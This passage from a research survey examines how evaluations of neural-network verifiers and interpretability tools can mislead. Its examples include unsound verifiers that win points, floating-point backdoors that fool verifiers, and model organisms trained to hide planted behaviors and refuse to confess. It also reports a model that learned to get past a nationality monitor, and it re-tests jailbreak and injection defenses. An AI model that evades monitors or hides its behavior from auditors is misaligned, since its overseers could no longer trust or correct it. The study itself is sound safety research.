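The bounds usually settle most cases early. The structural worst case for branch and bound is a property that holds by a narrow margin when many unsettled neurons affect the result, because the bounds stay too loose until the verifier has split on nearly all of those neurons. An instance is easy if the property has so many counterexamples that a simple attack finds one, or if it holds by such a wide margin that the first bound proves it.

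### How much of the competition is easy

The best-known public test of these tools is VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks (sets of related instances). Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

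Konstantin Kaulen, who also helped organize the competition, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, whose results can be used to estimate how many instances were easy. It looks for a counterexample with PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers. If that fails, it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if neither works. It never splits, so any instance it solves correctly can be solved without splitting. One of Kaulen's stated aims was to identify benchmarks that are now too easy to reveal differences between modern tools.

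SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the same kind of bounds with branch and bound, and it solved 3,164, or 94%. The results look very different for the two kinds of answer:

| Benchmark | Instances | Counterexamples, SuperSimple / winner | Proofs, SuperSimple / winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
| MalBeWare (malware detectors) | 150 | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 |
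| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 194 | 0 / 0 | 26 / 194 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 200 | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifiers) | 200 | 35 / 38 | 0 / 139 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 3,373 | 1,007 / 1,182 | 544 / 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The 85% probably overstates how easy counterexamples are to find, since nobody can count the ones that every tool missed. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to evade attacks like PGD, and SuperSimple found none of them.

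The total also depends heavily on safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters each. It supplies almost a third of the instances and more than half of SuperSimple's successes. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 32% of the instances and the winner solved 91%. The official ranking avoids this dependence on safeNLP by giving every benchmark equal weight. In that ranking, SuperSimple scored 665 points and the winner scored 2,344.

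However, SuperSimple is missing from the results of eight benchmarks, which have 558 instances in total. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, but some of these instances were clearly not hard, since seven other tools solved all 62 in a benchmark about predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. SuperSimple may have failed on some of them for another reason, such as a type of network or file that it couldn't process. It solved 55% of the instances in the 16 benchmarks where it has results. The 46% figure is therefore better read as the minimum share of the suite that simple methods can solve.

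SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had deliberately removed the pictures that plain CROWN could verify. This excluded part of the easy regime, so the winner's 266 proofs on these two benchmarks are good evidence that branch and bound helps. SuperSimple also proved nothing on a benchmark of image classifiers that Kaulen sampled by how long they took to verify, while the winner proved 27 properties.

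The competition includes hard instances as well as easy ones, and it clearly separates a minimal tool from a strong one. The overall share of instances solved is much less informative, because an easy counterexample counts as much as a difficult proof.

The official score has a different weakness. The organizers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points, so the best tool gets 100 however many instances it leaves unsolved. The winner received 100 for solving 38 of the 60 instances in Kaulen's benchmark. It also received 100 on a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 36 counterexamples and no tool proved any property. A reader who sees 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 could easily miss that instances no tool can solve don't lower any tool's score.

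### Networks cut to size

People who propose benchmarks have to choose networks that the tools can process, and they say so openly in their descriptions. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team made its models "relatively shallow and narrow" because transformers are difficult to verify. The models have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team also replaced layer normalization, a standard transformer component, with a different one.

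The same team proposed a benchmark based on YOLOv2, a network that locates objects in pictures. "For simplicity of verification", the team replaced the network's main part with "a much smaller network". In a benchmark on controlling a small drone, they replaced the equations of flight with a ReLU network, which removed the trigonometric functions.

For NN4Sys, the team and its collaborators "tailored the neural networks and their specifications" to the competition. One application, a database index, normally uses several small networks, and the first network's output determines which one runs next. This switch is awkward or impossible for the tools to verify, so the proposers trained one larger network instead.

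Time limits have a similar effect. The competition's rules cap the combined time limits of a benchmark's instances at six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this. Kaulen and colleagues report the same rule for 2025. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. To fit all 186 instances into six hours, the organizers now allow 116 seconds for each. A property that takes a day of splitting counts as unsolved for every tool, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

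The entrants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participating teams, and those that fall short go into a separate track, which had 245 instances in 2026. Teams have an incentive to vote for benchmarks that their tools can process, but the rule is also sensible because a benchmark that only one tool can read can't be used to compare tools.

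None of this makes the results wrong. A suite that no verifier could solve would be useless for ranking, and the proposers disclose what they changed. But the networks in the suite were selected, and later claims may omit that. The transformer benchmark shows that verifiers can prove properties of two- and three-layer transformers with a handful of attention heads. Shortening this to "verifiers now handle transformers" extends the claim to networks that the proposers left out because the tools would fail on them.

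However, size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the main track, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as the biggest of these transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of the network's properties. Fifteen took 9 to 27 seconds each, and the other three took more than 17 minutes each. The properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values in the picture. Changing one pixel probably leaves nearly all neurons settled, which would make verification easy even in a network this large.

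### Where a false proof goes unnoticed

A verifier that wrongly answers "holds" is more dangerous than one that gives up, because somebody may rely on the proof. The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they treat "holds" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, they won't catch a false proof.

This creates a conflict between testing a verifier's speed and testing its soundness. To make the transformer benchmark demanding, its proposers removed images that CROWN-like bounds could easily verify. They also removed images for which PGD found a counterexample within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. The remaining properties are hard to prove, but nearly all are probably true. The proposers warn that the benchmark may therefore miss soundness problems.

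The 2026 results show why the warning matters. The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties in this benchmark, in about a second each according to the published times. The overall winner proved 123 and ran out of time on the rest. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties to the winner's 127. ACT's method may work unusually well on small transformers, or ACT may have answered "holds" without a valid proof. Ladner and colleagues don't call any of these answers wrong, and the benchmark provides no way to check them. Since ACT had the most points, the winner's score on the benchmark fell to 61.5.

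Another tool, SobolBox, is clearly unsound. It samples many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs it can find, and returns "holds" if none of them violates the property. Its maker describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs and incurred two penalties. It tied for first place on two benchmarks, one with aircraft-taxiing networks and one with artificial networks that have only two inputs. Dense sampling may well give the right answer when there are so few inputs, but it doesn't prove that the property holds.

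The scoring rules allow an even cruder strategy, which is to answer "holds" every time without analyzing the network. No tool found a valid counterexample in four of the 24 benchmarks, which contain 484 instances in total, so a program using this strategy would have received full marks on them. It would have lost points on most other benchmarks, but the organizers count a negative benchmark score as zero. Based on the published results, it would have scored about 477 points overall, compared with 451 for SobolBox and 489 for nnenum, a genuine verifier.

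Keeping some instances with counterexamples in a benchmark is only a limited safeguard against unsound verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team left them in CIFAR-100, at about 18% of the benchmark, to help expose unsound tools. But SuperSimple's attack found 33 counterexamples there, and no tool found more. A dishonest or faulty verifier could run the same attack first and answer "holds" whenever the attack failed, so only counterexamples that the attack missed could expose it. If those 33 are the only counterexamples anyone found, as the counts suggest, this verifier would have incurred no penalty and beaten the winner by 2,000 points to 1,600.

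The organizers recorded 955 incorrect results for a tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, ten for ACT, two for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. An incorrect result can be either a false proof or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's maker, David Shriver, attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. Agate received no credit for any counterexample in the track, which fits this explanation, so its 955 incorrect results are weak evidence of whether its proofs were sound.

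The tools other than Agate made 180 errors, 140 of them on safeNLP. In that benchmark, the strongest tools settled every instance and 61% of the properties were violated, so a false proof is unlikely to go unnoticed. None of the 180 errors came from the four benchmarks without known counterexamples. The tools may have been equally unreliable there, since a false "holds" could not have been distinguished from a true one.

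A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than it seems. Two people built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software, yet it came second with no recorded errors. That record is some evidence of soundness, because many of the instances it faced, including those in safeNLP and SoundnessBench, would have exposed a false proof. But no tool's record provides much reassurance about its proofs on the transformer benchmark. The organizers eventually want to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to wait for a rival's counterexample.

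### Proofs about exact arithmetic

A correct proof may not apply to the network people actually run, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round. In single precision, which many networks use, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0 because the computer cannot store 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 exactly. The order of operations can also change the result. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> can give 0 in double precision, while 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 gives 1. Machines that do many additions in parallel may change the order between runs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same picture.

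Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these tiny differences into false proofs. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, using image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. Their method has three steps:

1. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify could prove it robust at one brightness but not at another less than a ten-millionth lower.
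2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label.
3. They made random changes of at most two ten-millionths to small patches of the altered picture, until rounding errors tipped the network into a wrong label.

Jia and Rinard repeated this for five ways of running the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. For each, they found altered pictures that the network mislabeled even though MIPVerify had reported that none existed. A random test picture would hardly ever reveal the problem, because the right label normally leads by far more than any rounding error, so they had to construct pictures that lay almost exactly on the boundary.

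Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. Zombori and colleagues (2021), as described by Szász and colleagues, exploited numerical errors in the optimization software that some complete verifiers rely on. Verifiers based on bound propagation can avoid this fault by always rounding their bounds outward, so that the true value stays within them.

Careful rounding doesn't close the remaining gap, as Szász and colleagues showed by building networks with a hidden switch. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that part of a network computes 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> and the network behaves normally if the result is 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic will find only the normal behavior. In single precision, the result is 0, and the designer can make the network do anything. The networks in the experiments detected features such as the precision and order of operations,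 and they misled every verifier tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network doesn't use exact arithmetic.

These failures matter mainly when there is an adversary. A developer who verifies an honestly trained network on ordinary pictures has little reason to worry about errors in the seventh decimal place. To plant the hidden switch, an attacker must control the network and know the machine that will run it. But Jia and Rinard point out that a company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier, who would have that control. Both papers suggest computing with whole or fixed-point numbers, for which rounding is absent or easy to bound.

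The competition has also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years, a counterexample could count as valid if it violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could receive credit for a proof and another for a counterexample on the same instance. In 2026, the organizers ran every submitted counterexample on fixed reference software and required its input to meet the limits exactly. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample no longer counted against tools that had answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and acknowledge that an input near the boundary may still violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another.

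## Interpretability tools tested on planted behaviors

One counterexample is enough to show that a verifier was wrong to report a property as proven. Mistakes by interpretability tools are harder to expose. Suppose a tool indicates that a language model has a hidden bias toward one country's interests. Nobody knows everything the model learned in training, so nobody can be certain the tool is right. If the tool finds no bias, it may have missed one, or the model may not have one.

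Researchers therefore create test cases where they already know the answer, much as SoundnessBench does for verifiers by hiding counterexamples. They train a language model to show a behavior they chose, then check whether someone who doesn't know the behavior can identify it with the tool. They call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

A tool's good score on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted behaviors, is evidence that it works on other models only if planted behavior is no easier to find than behavior that arises in ordinary training. But planting may leave marks that ordinary training doesn't. If a tool works by detecting those marks, its structural worst case is behavior that arose without them, and a test suite of planted behaviors doesn't include that case.

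### Traces of the planting

Researchers make most model organisms by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on data about one subject. The data may be chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the behavior, or synthetic documents, such as invented articles that describe the behavior or treat a false fact as true.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for marks of this training. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they computed the average difference at the middle layer:

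δ<sub>j</sub> = average of (h<sub>j</sub><sup>fine-tuned</sup> − h<sub>j</sub><sup>original</sup>).

Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, δ revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ translated into words such as "Culinary". δ was also used for *steering*, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model produced a cake-baking method.

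They repeated this for 33 organisms: 20 with planted false facts, six trained on harmful advice, six trained to hide a word in a guessing game, and one trained to express a love of cats. An AI agent that had the traces and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that had no traces but could ask 50 questions did so for 39%.

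Minder and colleagues treat this result as a limitation of the organisms rather than a success for their tool. When they applied the same analysis to chat training, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, they found few or no traces of it. They also compared some organisms with versions of the model from before chat training, so the difference included everything chat training had changed. The agent still identified the narrow subject just as well.

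They suspect overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can predict them better if it represents that subject whatever the input. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so constantly representing one of them wouldn't help in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, removing the trace made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

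### The same behavior, planted seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much a tool's score depends on the way researchers plant the behavior. They built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, with three harmless behaviors: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military.

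Each behavior was planted using seven training recipes. Six of them train a finished model further on transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either with or without unrelated data mixed in. A preference pair contains a better and a worse answer to the same request, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the better one more likely. The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of the model's normal training with the behavior worked into part of the data. It comes closest to how a behavior might arise by accident.

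A model that shows a behavior more often is probably easier to catch. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until organisms with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points of the integrated version. They then tried four tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
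- Steering works as in the earlier study.
- The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into the words they favor.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers.

Scores varied widely between recipes even though the behavior was equally strong. The ranking of the recipes also changed with the behavior, the tool and the base model, but integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in almost every comparison. Oracles identified the behavior in organisms made with integrated DPO only 10.8% of the time on average. The logit lens, however, did comparatively well on the integrated version of the Italian-food organism.

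The largest drop came from distillation. Szablewski and colleagues had each organism, the "teacher", write ordinary chat answers, then used them to train a clean "student" built on the other base model. They aimed for students that showed the behavior as often as their teachers did. Oracles identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms but only 16.3% in students. For students of teachers trained on preference pairs, the figure was 5.6%. This may be because students never see the stylistically odd training data, only their teachers' fairly normal answers.

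A student of a specially built teacher is also an artificial case, even if it is hard to read, so 16.3% doesn't estimate how well oracles would do on a commercial model. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters. But if the same behavior at the same strength can be two and a half times as hard to find, a score on organisms from one training recipe is weak evidence of how well the tool works in general. Luck in training probably doesn't explain the difference, since shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the scores for the cake organisms, the only ones tested this way.

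All these results also depend on comparing each organism with the model it came from. When Szablewski and colleagues ran the oracles and the logit lens without this comparison, both generally did worse. An outside auditor of a commercial model will seldom have an earlier version to compare it with. The developer will, but the two versions differ in everything that training changed, rather than in a single planted behavior.

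### Does mixing in unrelated data hide a behavior?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data. In their tests, adding one unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts already weakened the traces considerably. When there were equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject.

Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in equal amounts but got a different result. Mixing substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo organisms, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. They conclude that a mixed organism is not necessarily a harder test.

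Differences in how strongly the models believed the planted facts probably explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the number of texts about those facts fixed, and the models absorbed the facts less firmly as they added unrelated data, which should weaken the traces. Szablewski and colleagues removed this effect by matching the strength of belief. However, only Llama 3.2 1B lost much of its belief in the facts, and the traces in the other two models faded with a considerably smaller loss.

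The experiments also overlap less than they seem to. The earlier study mixed data only into organisms trained on synthetic documents, and it read the traces by steering and by translating them into words. Only two of the eight later comparisons involve synthetic documents. The later steering results were too sparse to be conclusive. The logit lens, the closest match to the earlier translation method, did tend to score lower on mixed organisms. Mixing may therefore weaken the trace that Minder and colleagues found without hiding the behavior from other tools.

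### Organisms damaged by their training

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behavior. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports that most of the published organisms it tested had much less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some also leaked their training data. One suite used synthetic documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 from a fictional company called Nexus. Of 18,584 completions from that suite's organisms, 15.2% mentioned one of the two names. In a sample of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the organism's hidden behavior as established fact.

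Readers who replied to the note dispute how much damage it found, but their objections don't explain the leaks. One of the suite's makers explains that they trained these models without reasoning, which probably accounts for the garbled reasoning that Arcadia Alignment also observed. Another reader points out that general knowledge hardly declined, and that a model trained to be poetic can be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

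*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned model organisms were very incoherent when asked the same question repeatedly, while leading commercial models did well. A model organism that gives a bad answer half the time may have no stable disposition for an interpretability tool to find.

Leaks make an organism easier to read, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that organisms with damaged general abilities were harder to read with one tool, the logit lens. Across 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, how well the logit lens revealed an organism's behavior had a correlation of 0.76 with its general knowledge and 0.61 with its chat quality. They also used a gentler method to retrain 80 organisms from another suite, which follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The logit lens improved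 most on those whose abilities recovered most.

Their own suite gave mixed results. They planted three biases in a model answering medical questions, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens showed this racial bias more clearly in organisms with more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). But for a bias toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, it showed the bias less clearly in organisms with better chat quality (−0.40). These are only correlations, and the training recipe may have affected both the damage to an organism's abilities and how readable its bias was.

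Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing in chat data unless there is some other reason to do it. In all six comparisons they made, it gave the model's written reasoning a recognizable style, such as extra bullet points. Their medical organisms had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing had nothing to fix. They instead suggest averaging the organism's weights with the original model's:

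W = (1 − q) · W<sub>original</sub> + q · W<sub>organism</sub>.

In one example, at q = 0.8, the planted bias was as strong as before and general performance moved back toward the original's. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to be useful.

A model organism can be a poor test even when its other abilities are intact. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes one that deliberately overlooks difficult security flaws in software but is otherwise close to its base model in ability. A tool tested on such a model is supposed to recover knowledge that the model has but doesn't reveal. However, no organism in the study could accurately describe all the difficult flaws, partly because the base models couldn't reliably find them either. If a model lacks the knowledge, failing to recover it doesn't show that the tool is flawed.

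### What AuditBench varies

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the suite with the PRISM-4 documents, was designed to depend less on one training recipe. It plants 14 behaviors, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. It plants each behavior in some models with transcripts and in others with synthetic documents, then trains all of them not to confess. The weaker version of this secrecy training only shows the model examples of answers that keep the secret, while the stronger version also penalizes confessions. The 14 behaviors, two planting methods and two versions of secrecy training give 56 models.

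An AI investigator chatted with each model, usually with one additional tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The table shows the average change in this rate with the five tools that read or alter activations.

| How the behavior was planted | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
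|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Weaker | About zero |
| Synthetic documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A benchmark with only the models in the first row would have shown that these tools help, but on the models in the last two rows, they distracted the investigator more than they helped.

The best tool overall has the model continue raw text without the chat format, using varied openings supplied by another model, and doesn't use activations. It raised the success rate to 58.0% overall and to 86.6% on the models in the first row. This fits how those models were trained, since a model trained on documents about its own secret tends to reproduce such documents when it writes freely. On transcript models with the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

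Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker training against confession, and this may have widened the gap. They also didn't match the strength of the behavior across recipes, so some of the differences may come from strength. They point out that all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose bad behavior arose more diffusely.

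In a reply to Arcadia Alignment, a team of independent researchers reports a tool that exploits the leaks. It collects many completions and ranks them by how much more likely they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. An investigator using this tool identified 73% of AuditBench's behaviors on average, and nearly all of those planted with synthetic documents. The team considers the leaks a problem with the organisms, because a model that was really hiding something would not leak its training documents.

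One safeguard is to vary the training recipe, and another is to add a control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five models with planted behaviors with a control model trained on the same prompts but with well-behaved answers. If a tool reacts equally to both models in a pair, it has detected the effects of training rather than the planted behavior.

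### Networks that have learned nothing

A more drastic control is to run the tool on a network with random weights. A tool meant to show what a network has learned should give clearly different results when the network has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Some kinds of map barely changed when they randomized the weights. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a picture will look sensible whatever the classifier has learned.

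Researchers have since run similar tests on *sparse autoencoders*, which try to break activations down into understandable parts. A sparse autoencoder approximates each list of activations x as a sum

x ≈ z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub>,

where the *d*'s are fixed directions learned from data, and all but a few of the *z*'s are zero for any given token. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, such as legal language. To check this, researchers usually have a language model describe a direction from texts that activate it. They then test whether a model can use the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, will do so.

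Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the directions the autoencoders found scored about as well for the random copies, especially at the larger sizes. But the directions in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A direction that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a random network still carries the information that the word was "Tuesday", so simple directions score high whether or not the network has learned anything.

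Other tests better separate autoencoders from a trained model and those from a random one. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that the trained model's autoencoders score higher on most tests that use labeled concepts. But some of the gap comes from the networks, not the autoencoders. In one of these tests, a simple classifier applied directly to the activations was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

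Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This version's directions scored 0.88 for ease of description, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also did about as well at editing facts, such as making a model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

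This version is less random than it sounds. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept unrelated to that starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the fact-editing score fell from around 0.73 to around 0.6, and in another type of autoencoder the share of variation captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The tests can therefore detect fully random directions, though a score of 0.6 is still uncomfortably high for them.

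Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations, which they made by adding up, on average, 20 of 3,200 known directions. Because they knew the directions, they could check how many each autoencoder recovered. When all directions were equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. When the frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to real language models, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

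All four types still captured about 71% of the variation, but the directions they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. Very rare directions barely affect the 71% figure because it is an average, so an autoencoder can miss them and still score well, just as one exposed record hardly affects a pooled privacy score. Missing rare directions is a serious weakness for safety work, where the behavior of interest may appear only in rare situations.

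### Lies without reliable labels

Many researchers hope to catch models that deceive their developers. A *deception probe* is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model is being deceptive. To train and test one, researchers need examples labeled honest or deceptive. The easy way is to instruct the model to lie, or place it in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, and label its answers accordingly. But a probe can do well on such examples by detecting some other difference between the two groups, such as the instruction to lie.

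Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need to evaluate deception detectors. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, where the model causes a false belief to achieve something. They contrast an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

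Even a suspicious case can be hard to label. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favoring certain nationalities when it summarized loan applications, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may simply have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Nobody knows which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether a good detector should raise an alarm.

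Role-play causes a similar problem, since a model told to act as a dishonest trader may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

Researchers can test whether a model's behavior is strategy or habit by varying what the other party seems to believe and seeing whether the behavior changes. For example, if a dog whines at the door because it wants to play, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining works. This kind of investigation takes a lot of work for each behavior. Using model organisms doesn't avoid that work, because researchers still have to find out why a model trained to deceive does so.

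Researchers eventually built harder tests for image classifiers and jailbreak defenses and measured the failures. Nobody can yet build such a test for strategic deception with much confidence, so it is unknown whether probes that catch instructed lies would fail it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that detectors trained on simple cases may carry over to complex ones, as has often happened in machine learning, but checking this would require examples of strategic deception that researchers still lack.

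### Easy organisms as a first hurdle

Researchers can defend using easy model organisms as a first test. A tool that can't find an obvious planted behavior is unlikely to find a subtle one, so tests that take little effort can weed out bad tools before anyone runs more demanding ones. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, mostly warn against relying on narrow fine-tuning, but they offer some support for this view. Companies sell narrow fine-tuning to customers, so some deployed models resemble these organisms. A real scheming model's plans might also leave traces in its activations during unrelated tasks, as planted facts do.

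Some results fit the defense of testing on easy model organisms. On AuditBench, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering toward honesty lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Tests on easy model organisms alone would have been enough to raise doubts about all three methods.

Using an easy organism as a first hurdle works only if organisms that are easy for one tool are also easy for the others, and the evidence is against this. Damaged organisms tend to leak their training data, which helps tools that read the model's text, but the logit lens often did worse on them. A tester who used a damaged organism as the first hurdle could therefore reject the logit lens because of a fault in the organism. Before counting a failure against a tool, testers should check that the organism is undamaged and contains the kind of signal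 the tool is designed to read.

Success on planted behaviors is also weaker evidence than defenders of these tests suggest. On AuditBench, tools that read or alter activations helped with the easiest models but made results worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. Developers who keep whatever works on easy models may therefore end up with tools that are good at detecting traces of the planting process, and testing on more models made the same way would not reveal the problem.

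## How often it happens, and how far the counts can be trusted

Most of the evidence on how often tests mislead comes from re-tests of defenses against attacks, which researchers have run in batches since 2017. In another of these re-tests, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defenses that run an optimization every time they classify a picture, to clean the picture or adjust the model.

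The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate. The interval is calculated as if the methods had been randomly sampled, but none of them were.

| Re-test | Methods | How chosen | Failed | Standard of failure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detectors of adversarial examples | The first seven papers on the subject | 10 of 10 | An adapted attack evaded it | Above 69% |
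| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Image-classifier defenses | Every eligible paper at one conference | 7 of 9 | An adapted attack broke it fully or partly | 40–97% |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Image-classifier defenses without random parts | Models they could obtain from recent papers | 13 of 49 | Robust accuracy over 10 points below the reported figure | 15–41% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Image-classifier defenses | Picked from three conferences to show different ideas | 13 of 13 | Robustness well below the original claim | Above 75% |
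| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | Defenses that optimize during use | A "representative variety" | 9 of 9 | Any drop from the reported accuracy | Above 66% |
| Aerni and colleagues, 2024 | Privacy defenses | Five representative approaches | 5 of 5 | Leaked far more about exposed records than the standard test suggested | Above 48% |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Jailbreak and injection defenses | Picked to cover a range of techniques | 12 of 12 | An adapted attack usually succeeded | Above 74% |
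| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Injection defenses | The five of ten that stopped nearly all static attacks | 4 of 5 | Attack success rate rose | 28–99% |

The rows add up to 73 failures in 112 tests, or 65%, but that figure means very little because the studies define failure differently and some methods, such as adversarial training and the injection filter PIGuard, are counted twice. For similar reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, does not pool results across incompatible outcomes.

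### What counts as a failure

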